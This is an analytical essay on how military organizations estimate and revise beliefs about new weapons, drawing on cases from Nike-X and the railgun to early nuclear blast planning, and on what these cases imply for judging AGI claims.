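# How military organizations form and revise beliefs about transformative technologies, and what that means for AGI

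## What a military has to judge about a new technology

Armed forces have to judge how useful a new technology will be in war years before anyone can know, and they are often wrong. In 1966 the US Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. The effort produced only one operational site, which opened in 1975. The government shut it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.

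*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) uses the episode as one of several examples of American overconfidence about weapons. The example is slightly odd, because Resor was talking about engineering, and the Army did get a site running. The site closed over money and the likely size of a Soviet attack, neither of which a better-engineered interceptor would have settled. A military can correctly predict that a machine will work and still misjudge its usefulness.

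### Feasibility, effect and rivals' progress

It helps to separate three questions about a new technology: whether and when it will work (feasibility), what it will do in a war against an enemy who adapts (effect), and how far along other states are with it (rivals' progress).

The same people can be too high on one of these judgments and too low on another, so calling them optimists or pessimists can hide most of what they got wrong. In the early 1970s the United States deployed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let a single missile strike several widely separated targets. American officials were right that MIRVs would work, but they badly underestimated the Soviet Union. They assumed that nobody would match American skill at miniaturization for a generation, yet the Soviets soon had MIRVs of their own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Because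 the officials misjudged their rival, they also misjudged what effect MIRVs would have. By Lin's account, each side ended up able to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

Feasibility also comes in degrees, since a weapon can fire successfully and still not be usable on a ship. The US Navy's railgun, which used electric current instead of explosive propellant, launched projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests. But its barrels wore out quickly, it fired slowly, and ships could not spare the power it needed. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million.

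Judging a forecast requires a date as much as a definition. In 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation program that became GPS because its military users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Today GPS is in nearly every mobile American military platform, and the armed forces worry about depending on it too much. A 1977 prediction that GPS would transform ground combat might have been too high for 1991 and about right for 2020. An overestimate is therefore a judgment that proves too high on a stated question by a stated date, and an underestimate is one that proves too low.

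Lin thinks this pattern is common and cites Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. One reason is that early forecasters think of direct uses. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has pointed out that electricity mattered in war through radio, radar and semiconductors, and hardly at all as a way to electrocute enemy troops. Lin picked most of these cases to illustrate excessive optimism, so although they show that such errors happen, they can't be used to estimate how often.

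### What counts as AGI

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change how wars are fought or who can win them, not just improve existing weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* similarly distinguishes lasting strategic change from temporary disruption on the battlefield. The current candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

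The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act passed in December 2025, requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials and officers to analyze where AI is heading, how it would affect military operations, and what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI. These topics match feasibility, effect and rivals' progress almost exactly. Congress did not define AGI. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), defined it as covering systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That definition still leaves room for argument, since a system could qualify on its potential alone.

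Other definitions set the bar elsewhere:

- OpenAI's charter, as 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recounts, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure across ten equally weighted abilities. They say outright that they are not measuring economic value. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories.
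- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed in September 2026, holds that AGI arrived with language models. On this view generality is one dimension and level of intelligence another, so a system can be general without being especially clever.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions like Hendrycks's altogether, arguing that human thinking is not general either.

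In September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Astra scored 62.7% on one prominent benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles with the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about a model or a whole system.

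Official vocabulary is changing too. President Trump has relabeled AI as a whole "Super intelligence" (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*), although the phrase originally meant something else. If a defense ministry says AGI is five years away without saying which definition of AGI it means, its readers learn very little.

### What it means for an organization to believe something

An organization has no mind, so "the Navy believed" is shorthand for what its papers or conduct show. The phrase can rest on at least five kinds of evidence: written estimates, doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight), budgets, war plans, and officers' private views. These often conflict, even when everyone involved is honest.

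Budgets are the easiest evidence of belief to misread. The railgun cost roughly $33 million a year. A navy might sensibly pay that for a small chance at a gun with a range of over 200 nautical miles, so the spending does not show that admirals thought the gun would probably work. War plans can make a military look more skeptical than it is, because planners have to prepare for next year's war with next year's equipment. A plan that leaves out a new weapon may reveal nothing about what its writer expects in twenty years. Doctrine sets out what officers should assume, but some of them will privately doubt it. A written estimate comes closest to a plain statement of belief, if its writers say how sure they are.

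Historians can usually read testimony, published doctrine and most budgets soon after the fact, but estimates and war plans tend to stay secret much longer. In August 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that MIRV was the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The government's official documentary series printed the memorandum in 2010. Private views survive in diaries, letters and interviews. Interviews need the most care, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that experts take full credit for judgments that later look wise and explain away the ones that do not. A diary entry written at the time is therefore better evidence of doubt than a later memoir.

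Public testimony has a different weakness. Resor was speaking at a defense budget hearing, to the people who would decide whether to pay. His testimony is good evidence of what the Army wanted Congress to think, but weaker evidence of what the Army's engineers thought. It is safest to name the record and its date ("the Army's testimony of 1966") and to attribute a belief to the whole organization only where several kinds of record agree.

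### How to score an estimate fairly

Suppose a general estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. Friedman (2025) uses this case in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* to show that we can't tell from a single outcome whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual remedy is to collect many judgments and check whether the things people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Psychologists call this calibration. A related measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false). Giving 75% to a true claim scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

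Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them students at defense colleges. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. But these were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO members outspend the rest of the world on defense, so they show officials' intuitions before any staff work. Studies of real intelligence estimates have had mixed results. A study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts on the Middle East found too little confidence, while a study of 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation found too much at first and improvement later.

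Technology estimates are harder to score in bulk because the events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the most important judgments are often secret. Still, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) shows what a fair attempt looks like. The two US Army researchers gathered forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. They excluded work with no clear date, including a 1992 assessment they considered insightful, and statements too vague to check, such as a "growing role of information". Ten senior Army scientists scored the remaining 81 statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A technology counted as real if someone, in any country, had built a complete system and qualified it through testing, or had put it on sale or into use. The scientists did not consider whether it had mattered in a war, because there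 might not be a war during the forecast period.

Measured forecast accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later summary, puts accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. An earlier study that it cites found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead had succeeded. That study counted a forecast as a success only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by at most six years in either direction. Under the 2018 rule, a technology that arrives early counts as a success, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

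The higher figure has two limitations. Kott and Perconti scored only predictions that something would exist, so forecasters were not marked down for weapons they failed to foresee. The figure is also about feasibility, so it is consistent with the disappointments Lin describes, many of which concern effect.

Scoring an estimate fairly requires a stated question, a stated date, and an account of what was knowable at the time, because a reasonable estimate can turn out wrong and a poor one can turn out right by luck. Whether Laird's confidence about MIRV was unreasonable in 1971 depends on the evidence about Soviet engineering that American officials had, or could have had, that summer, even though it looks foolish given the Soviet missiles that followed.

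### How a belief should change with new evidence

Most evidence about a new weapon arrives as a report from somebody, often somebody who is building it. As Lin remarks in Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a podcast, people can paint a flattering picture of a technology precisely because nobody has it yet. The rule for weighing such reports is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

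**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The prior odds are the odds before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an official gives a weapon a 30% chance of working, which is odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A candid testing office would report favorably 90% of the time if the weapon works and 30% of the time if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Its favorable report raises the odds to about 1.29, a probability of 56%. Another office nearly always announces success, perhaps because its funding depends on the program. It would report favorably 95% of the time if the weapon works and 80% of the time if it does not. That ratio is only about 1.19, so a favorable report from this office should raise the official's estimate from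 30% to 34%.

| Who sends the favorable report | Likelihood ratio | After one report | After five independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid office | 3 | 56% | 99% |
| Office that nearly always reports success | 1.19 | 34% | 50% |

In the last column, the right figure after five reports from the habitually cheerful office is about 50%. An official who takes them for candid reports reaches 99%. The official's arithmetic is correct and no report contains a false statement, so the whole error comes from misjudging the source. Even 50% is too high if the reports are not independent, because five briefings on the same test flight are close to one piece of evidence.

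An unfavorable report from the cheerful office is stronger evidence than a favorable one. The office sends an unfavorable report only 5% of the time if the weapon works, but 20% of the time if it does not. One such report should therefore lower the official's estimate that the weapon works from 30% to about 10%, a much larger change than a favorable report would justify.

All of this requires the official to know roughly how often an office has praised weapons that later failed, which requires a record of past judgments and their outcomes. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Participants in every group Friedman surveyed said this kind of feedback was new to them.

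## Why members of an organization come to share an estimate

An office can report success nearly every time without anyone lying. Its members may agree because they have seen the same evidence, and they may be right. But the ordinary work of proposing, funding and staffing a program also produces agreement, and can do so whether or not the weapon is effective.

### From proposal to shared estimate

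A new weapon usually begins with people who have a mission and need money to carry it out. The Office of Naval Research, which worked on the railgun, was offering the Navy a better way to hit distant targets from ships, something the Navy already wanted to do. Such an office competes for funds with the rest of its own service and with the other services. Lin cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who observed that competition between the services becomes more bitter as the military budget shrinks.

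Choosing the most promising of several proposals inflates the estimate of its value, even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten offices propose weapons that would each be worth 50 on some scale, and each office's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65 on average, so a service that funds that proposal will overestimate the weapon's value by about 15 points. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The service can correct for it by marking down the winning estimate before acting on it, but the winning office has little reason to suggest doing so.

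The people running a program know the most about it. A program cannot prove its worth if Congress or the Pentagon ends it early, so, as Lin points out, its manager has good reason to keep the reports at least cautiously optimistic. Some problems also go unreported as information moves up the chain of command. If each of four levels passes on 70% of the problems it hears about, the top learns of about 24% of them (0.7⁴). This can happen without anyone hiding very much. It is quite normal for a colonel to leave out three problems in ten because the engineers are already working on them.

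Promotion makes the estimate last, because officers whose programs looked successful rise and later judge other people's proposals and careers. This can work against a technology as easily as for it. FDD's *United States Cyber Force* (2024), a monograph from a Washington think tank, argues that officers with no keyboard experience command cyber units, although nobody would give an infantry unit to an officer who had never fired a rifle. FDD is campaigning for a separate cyber service, which gives it a reason to stress the mismatch. Still, if few senior officers have done cyber work, few can tell a good briefing about it from a bad one.

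By the time an estimate reaches a service chief or a cabinet secretary, many offices have endorsed it. Under the updating rule, even many endorsements are weak evidence if the offices all relied on the same few tests.

### Four theories of military innovation

Scholars of military innovation study when armed forces adopt a major new way of fighting. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) describes four schools of thought, which emphasize relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. These schools mainly study change, so we have to infer what they imply about error.

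Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argues that militaries left to themselves mostly keep doing what they already do. They change when civilian leaders start to fear defeat and intervene, usually with the help of a maverick officer who has the expertise they lack. If that is right, mistaken estimates should last longest when civilian leaders see little risk of defeat, and the correction should come from outside the service.

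Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that the decisive struggle happens inside the service. Respected senior officers develop what Rosen calls a new theory of victory and open a career path so that younger officers who practice the new way of fighting can reach high rank. In American naval aviation, a standard example, Rear Admiral William Moffett worked to ensure that officers could fly and still become admirals. An article in Small Wars Journal calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", which is a little misleading because senior officers lead the process. On Rosen's account, an error can survive for decades after the evidence contradicts it, because the officers who know better take that long to reach command.

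Posen and Rosen explain Britain's air defense in 1940 differently. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the British minister for coordinating defense, pressed the Royal Air Force to put fighters ahead of bombers. Its leaders objected because they thought air forces won wars by bombing. In 1940 those fighters, directed with the help of radar, held off the German air force. Posen credits civilian intervention. Rosen replies that air force officers had been working on air defense since the First World War, so the civilians were speeding up something the service had already begun. Both could be partly right, but Posen's account suggests that governments should intervene through a minister, while Rosen's suggests that they should look at which officers are promoted.

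Scholars who emphasize rivalry between services predict that services will overestimate their own weapons whenever responsibility for a mission is unsettled, because each service then has a reason to claim that its weapon can do the job.

Cultural theories focus on assumptions that officers hardly notice they are making. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) examines why the French army adopted a defensive doctrine between the wars. The French left distrusted a long-service professional army, and in 1928 parliament cut conscription to one year. French officers took it for granted that one-year conscripts could only fight a slow, tightly controlled defensive battle, and planned accordingly. Civilians thus helped cause the error that Posen would expect them to fix. Kier's account also implies that debate inside the army would not have helped much, because both sides accepted the faulty premise.

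Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel understood guided weapons and the accompanying sensors. Americans built many of the weapons first, but Soviet theorists argued earlier that these weapons would change war as a whole. Israel used them in combat and theorized about them late. Adamsky attributes the differences to national habits of thought. His explanation implies that two militaries with much the same evidence can make different mistakes, and that a military can own a technology without understanding it.

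The theories also make different, testable predictions about how incentives affect beliefs. If careers and budgets drive beliefs, people should be most optimistic about the weapons that benefit them, but if culture does, they should share the organization's optimism even where they have nothing to gain.

### The Cyber Command experiment

US Cyber Command, created in 2010, is the American military's command for operations through computer networks. In *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, Demarest, Jost and Schub (2024) ran a survey experiment on its officials and repeated it on a sample of the public. They asked how useful a weapon would be for coercion, which means using threats or limited harm to make an opponent change its behavior. Each person was randomly assigned a question about either a cyber or a conventional weapon, so differences in the average answers can be attributed to the type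 of weapon.

Cyber Command's officials rated the two kinds of weapon with no statistically significant difference for coercion or battlefield effects. They were more optimistic than the public about coercion in every domain. Demarest and colleagues attribute that gap to organizational culture rather than to self-interest or technical expertise. They conclude that an estimate can depend more on who assesses a technology than on which technology it is.

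Self-interest seems unlikely to explain these answers, because an official trying to protect Cyber Command's budget should rate cyber weapons above bombs and missiles, and these officials did not. Expertise does not fit well either, since we might expect people who understand the technical differences between a computer intrusion and an air strike to rate them differently. The remaining explanation is a general confidence that force, or the threat of it, gets results, which a military culture could plausibly teach.

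Ratings that are statistically indistinguishable may still differ, because a small sample can miss a real difference, and officials are hard to recruit. Reid's dissertation on fear and optimism about cyber conflict, *The Birth of a Domain*, includes a separate experiment with 1,000 US residents but only 64 cyber experts. An experiment that split 64 people into two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is large.

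The comparison with the public doesn't show whether the officials are too confident about coercion or the public is too doubtful. It also doesn't show that the organization caused the difference, because people who already believe in the use of force may be more likely to join. And because the experiment only surveyed members of one American command, it can't show how much their views change through staff work and argument before they reach a president.

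### Sincere optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Lin sorts the causes of excessive optimism into psychological, cultural and organizational ones. Several of the psychological causes concern how people handle incomplete evidence. The planning fallacy is the habit of forecasting from a program's best case while ignoring how similar programs went. People who dislike ambiguity also tend to seize on early information and stop looking for more. In weapons programs this favors optimism, because a program rarely starts without some encouraging result.

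Motivated reasoning is subtler. Without noticing, people apply a lower standard of proof to claims they like than to claims they dislike. Lin uses this to explain what the physicist Herbert York called the fallacy of the last move, the belief that one new weapon will give a lasting advantage. Any official can see in principle that an enemy will respond, but the officials who expected no quick Soviet answer to MIRV had strong reasons to hope there would be none.

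The main cultural cause is the American military's "can-do" ethos. Refusing to accept defeat is useful for a soldier, but it is a poor basis for estimating whether a laser will work. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said in 1983 that strategic defense was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems that might develop". The missile defense program he was describing, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no defensive weapons. Lin also mentions memories of the Second World War, in which radar and the atomic bomb seemed to have decided the outcome. Historians still argue about how much they did, but the popular belief that they were decisive encourages people to expect the same of the next invention.

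The estimates described so far are sincere. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval or money. A program manager who privately gives a weapon a 30% chance of success but tells Congress that success is near is misrepresenting the forecast. If the manager has come to believe that success is near, the same statement is sincere. Lin observes that outsiders cannot know for certain whether a forecast is sincere, and that the effect on the institution may be identical either way.

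Sincere and deliberate overestimates may well have the same effect on a budget, but they need different remedies. Better evidence can change the mind of someone who sincerely believes a mistaken estimate. A manager who knew the truth all along will respond only if exaggeration is penalized. Historians can sometimes tell the two apart later. Private papers may contradict an official's testimony, or the official may have praised a weapon in public while refusing to risk anything on it. A service that gives up a proven weapon to make room for a new one probably believes its own claims about the new one.

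### Nike-X, the railgun and Future Combat Systems

Resor's confidence about Nike-X had a precedent. In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's director of research and development, told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, Nike-X's predecessor. The Army then replaced Zeus's single interceptor with two and used a new type of radar. Morse may have known only people who agreed with him, but he and Resor were both addressing Congress, where one would expect strategic misrepresentation.

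The mission also kept changing. In 1967 the government announced a thin nationwide defense against Chinese missiles, and in 1969 a new administration assigned the system to protect American missile silos. A technology that is repeatedly given new missions may have supporters who care more about building it than about what it is for. But elected administrations made those changes, so the Army's interests can't fully explain them. The evidence was also limited, because engineers could test an interceptor on a range but not against a large Soviet attack. Most of what they learned was about the easier question of whether an interceptor worked under test conditions.

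Lin quotes praise for the railgun from people including a program manager and a program officer at the Office of Naval Research, a naval officer, and a former vice president of BAE Systems, a defense contractor. The program officer was still describing a "revolutionary leap" in 2017, four years before the Navy cancelled the project. Some of them had an obvious stake in it, so their praise is weak evidence that the gun would work. They were not necessarily lying, though, because enthusiasts tend to choose such jobs and then spend their days with other enthusiasts. The Navy as an organization handled the project fairly well. It kept its investment small, kept its ordinary guns, and stopped when it could not solve the technical problems.

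In the early 2000s the Army began Future Combat Systems, a program to equip whole brigades with lighter vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and guided munitions, all joined by a network. It spent at least $19 billion before the program was cancelled, nearly forty times the $500 million spent on the railgun. A 2012 report by the research organization RAND, which Lin quotes, found a belief within the program that "managers needed to maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated, and should not dwell on problems.

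That is the clearest evidence in the three cases for a cultural cause, because it describes how people in the program thought they ought to behave. The attitude must have been especially harmful in this program because the light vehicles were supposed to survive by knowing where the enemy was, so the team designing their armor needed to hear promptly about any trouble with the sensors or the network. But RAND reported after the program had failed. People who look back on a failure are quick to notice forced cheerfulness, which they might have remembered as good leadership if the vehicles had worked.

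The same caution applies to the whole list of causes, because successful programs also have determined managers, competitors for funding and encouraging early tests. The causes explain how people could have been too optimistic about these three weapons, but without a comparison group of successful programs, they do not help much to predict which program will fail next.

### When a service resists a technology

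The steps that inflate an estimate can also lower one. The air force leaders who objected to Inskip's fighters had built their careers and their service's independence on bombing. Spending on fighters took money away from bombers, and a successful defense would undermine the claim that bombers could not be stopped. People in that position were unlikely to judge fighters generously.

An organization can also resist a technology by giving low status to work that uses it. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021) traces how the US military has long treated intelligence, computing and communications as support for fighting, and therefore as less prestigious than fighting. Through the 1990s and early 2000s, leaders who wanted to raise the status of computer network operations had to argue that these were a kind of warfighting. An officer could accept that such operations worked and still not consider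 them part of his or her own job.

If a technology gains standing only by resembling a weapon, its supporters have a reason to describe it as one, and underestimating it in one decade can encourage overestimating it in the next. This is speculation, but it would fit with Cyber Command's officials rating cyber and conventional weapons so similarly.

*Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) describes how the Army eventually made room for these specialists after "culture entrepreneurs" inside the service worked from below to establish a separate cyber branch with its own culture. The case fits Posen's theory poorly because civilians did not lead the effort. It fits Rosen's better because a new branch can offer a new career path, although Rosen would expect senior officers to create it.

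Military services do not always resist a technology that threatens their main weapon. The battleship was the US Navy's main weapon between the wars, yet *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the American services in the 1920s and 1930s, credits war games at the Naval War College with producing a doctrine for aircraft carriers before the Navy had a carrier in operation. It probably helped that officers could use the games to find out what carriers might do without first giving up a battleship.

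Nobody knows which error is more common. A cancelled weapon leaves spending records, a hearing and often a report, but there is very little evidence of a weapon that a service never funded. A count of known mistakes will therefore tend to make militaries look more gullible than they are.

### Innovation that weakens a force

Most writing on military innovation treats it as a good thing. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, attributes this partly to how scholars select cases. An earlier survey of the field found that scholars in practice counted a change as an innovation only if it made a military more effective. Rosen looked for harmful American innovations, but reported no clear cases and left the subject out. Theories built almost entirely on successes are better at explaining why militaries are slow to adopt good ideas than why they adopt bad ones.

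Kuo's own theory starts from a gap between what a government asks of a service and the resources it provides. When commitments grow while resources shrink, the service is tempted to gamble on a new capability that it hopes will let it do more with less. To fund the new capability, it cuts older ones before it has good reason to trust the new one. In war, the service may discover that the new capability cannot do the job alone and that its members have forgotten how to do things the old way.

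British and German tank forces are the main example. Both armies innovated between the wars. The Germans mechanized the cooperation between arms that they had developed by 1918. The British built armored brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no help from infantry or artillery. The British brigades performed poorly against the Germans in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. Kuo offers this as a test of the theory's plausibility, which seems right, because the armies also differed in commanders, equipment and experience, and one campaign can't show how much of the British trouble came from doctrine.

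An innovation strengthens a force only if it creates more fighting power than it destroys, so an estimate of a new weapon is incomplete unless it includes what the service will give up. Kuo's dissertation therefore warns against treating innovation as a measure of military power. Lin adds the examples of the German V-2 missile and Me-262 jet fighter of the Second World War. Both were technically far ahead of ordinary weapons, and engineers who said they would work were correct, but both consumed resources that Germany needed for conventional arms.

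The usual defense of optimism is that without it nobody would try anything. Lin accepts this, and cites the political scientist Dominic Johnson's argument that overconfidence can be useful in uncertain contests because it makes people seize opportunities and persist after setbacks. Research on company executives is mixed. One study found that overconfident chief executives were better at exploiting opportunities to innovate, while another found that they distorted their firms' investments and overestimated the returns.

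Persistence is valuable, but people can try something without believing that it will succeed. If a weapon would be worth $10 billion and has a 10% chance of working, it is worth spending up to $1 billion to find out, and everyone involved can put the chance at 10% throughout. But an office that gives an estimate of 10% has to compete for money with offices that give estimates of 80%.

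## Nuclear weapons: what planners measured and what they left out

President Roosevelt funded the atomic bomb in secret because he feared that Germany would build one first, and most of the officers planning America's postwar forces did not know it existed. The American military therefore began forming its judgments of the bomb almost from scratch in August 1945, and officers and their advisers spent the next fifteen years revising them.

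### Doubts that it would work

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. A government committee met that October to consider the idea. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled the Army's representative, an ordnance officer named Keith Adamson, saying that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee provided $6,000 for materials.

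The most senior doubter was Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. In April 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran America's wartime military research, explained the bomb to the new president, Harry Truman. Truman's memoirs quote Leahy's reaction: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had once run the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, and he later blamed the mistake on his long experience there. He was an expert in chemical explosives, which have very little in common with a nuclear chain reaction. By 1950 he wanted the United States to have more and better atomic bombs than any potential enemy, according to *A-BOMBING OF JAPAN WAS NEEDLESS*, a newspaper report on his memoirs.

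People closer to the project made better predictions. In September 1944, Bush told the Secretary of War that a bomb equal to about 10,000 tons of high explosive could be demonstrated before August 1, 1945 (*A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, Notre Dame Magazine). The first test took place on July 16 and released about 21 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Bush was right about the date, but his estimate of the power was about half the actual figure. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reports that predictions before the test ranged from zero to 45 kilotons. In a letter reproduced in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, reported success "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone", which was not quite true because the highest prediction had exceeded the actual yield.

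Leahy's doubt concerned feasibility, and one explosion was enough to end it. The questions that came next were much harder to test.

### A bigger bomb or a new purpose

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the government's official study of wartime bombing, calculated that 220 B-29 bombers carrying conventional bombs could have done the same damage as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The United States had already sent larger fleets against Japanese cities, so a reasonable officer could see the atomic bomb as a way to do what the air force already did with fewer planes. The aircraft designer Alexander de Seversky went further, arguing in *Reader's Digest* in February 1946 that the Hiroshima bomb would have done little more damage to a modern American city than a large conventional bomb.

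Most air generals did not go that far. In the fall of 1945 Carl Spaatz and two other generals reported that atomic weapons had revolutionized war, but they recommended a force much like the one they had, with heavy bombers, overseas bases and a large conventional bombing fleet. The recommendation suited officers who wanted an independent air force built around bombers. It also reflected a shortage of atomic bombs, of which the United States still had only about fifty in mid-1948.

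Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, thought the change went deeper. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he switched from studying sea power to nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. He went on to edit *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he wrote with Wolfers and other colleagues. He conceded that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but argued that atomic bombs could do the same to a whole country in days.

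Brodie (1946) argued in *Implications for Military Policy* that air defense could keep up with attack before the atomic bomb, because shooting down part of each raid was often good enough. His example was the best day of London's defense against German flying bombs in 1944, when the defenders stopped 97 out of 101. He observed that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record good.

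If defense could not work, only the fear of retaliation could protect a country. Brodie reasoned that retaliation would make an aggressor suffer more, even if it won, than any defeated nation ever had. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, and having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference. The first job was therefore to make sure the United States could strike back after being attacked. Until then, the military had existed chiefly to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

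Brodie added that the military could have almost no useful purpose other than averting war, which was too strong. Four years later American troops were fighting a large conventional war in Korea. His argument also assumed that both sides could retaliate, but in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. His essay was an impressive forecast of a world still some years away, but a poor guide for an officer planning for 1948.

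Truman also regarded the bomb as more than just a larger explosive. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, military leaders pressed him for access to the weapons in July 1948, during the Berlin airlift, and he refused and lectured them on how destructive the bombs were. Despite the agreement that the bomb was special, planners still had to quantify the damage one would do.

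### How blast became predictable

A nuclear explosion above a city destroys it mainly through blast and fire. The blast is a wave of compressed air that crushes buildings. Engineers measure it as overpressure, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. Heat from the fireball ignites paper, curtains and wood over a wide area almost at once, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and stoves. If enough of these fires burn together, the hot air above them rises and draws in powerful winds from every side, creating a mass fire, or firestorm.

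For decades, American war planners calculated the damage nuclear weapons would do by blast but not by fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian Lynn Eden explains this omission using what she calls an organizational frame. As the historian of technology Thomas Hughes quotes her, a frame determines "what counts as problems", how an organization represents them, and what it will accept as a solution.

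The focus on blast predated the atomic bomb. American air doctrine before and during the Second World War called for precision bombing of particular factories and installations, which required knowing how much explosive would wreck a given building. The Belfer Center's summary of *Whole World on Fire* traces the later skill at predicting nuclear blast to this doctrine. The bomb's builders also thought in terms of blast. In *Height of Burst of the Gadget*, Penney (1944) considered how high to explode the bomb by comparing grades of blast damage to houses. German flying-bomb attacks had shown that people could repair the lighter grade faster than expected, which favored aiming for the heavier one. Fire entered his argument indirectly, because heavy damage caused many casualties and so made firefighting harder.

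After the war, the surveyors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, notes that some of them were annoyed because fire had spoiled the evidence. The British Mission to Japan likewise gave damage figures for blast alone and warned readers to keep the "grave problem of fire" in mind. Focusing on blast was sensible for a surveyor, because an engineer can learn little from a burned-out building about what overpressure would have knocked it down.

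Analysts then used the measurements to predict atomic damage. The first schemes for doing so date from 1947 and 1948, according to *City on fire* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004). By the early 1950s Air Force intelligence had a system of vulnerability numbers, which rated how well each type of target would resist blast. A planner could look up the number for a steel-framed factory, for example, combine it with the weapon's power and its likely distance from the target, and read off the chance of a given level of damage. The specialists who built the system included civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock. Brode, a physicist who spent decades on nuclear effects, says nobody with comparable knowledge of fire took part.

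Testing widened the gap between what planners knew about blast and what they knew about fire. On March 17, 1953, a Nevada test called Annie flattened a wooden house on camera, and the pictures became famous. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) recounts, from Eden's research, that the testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could observe the blast properly. Cunningham (2005) quotes the physicist Theodore Postol, who complained that whole structures were burning down in such tests while the staff worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

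Frankel and colleagues explain that blast got steady attention and healthy funding because officials considered it the main cause of damage and easier to calculate than fire. Air is much the same everywhere, so engineers can scale up results from small explosions. Fire is harder to predict because it depends on the weather, on what a building contains, and on whether the blast wave blows out the first flames.

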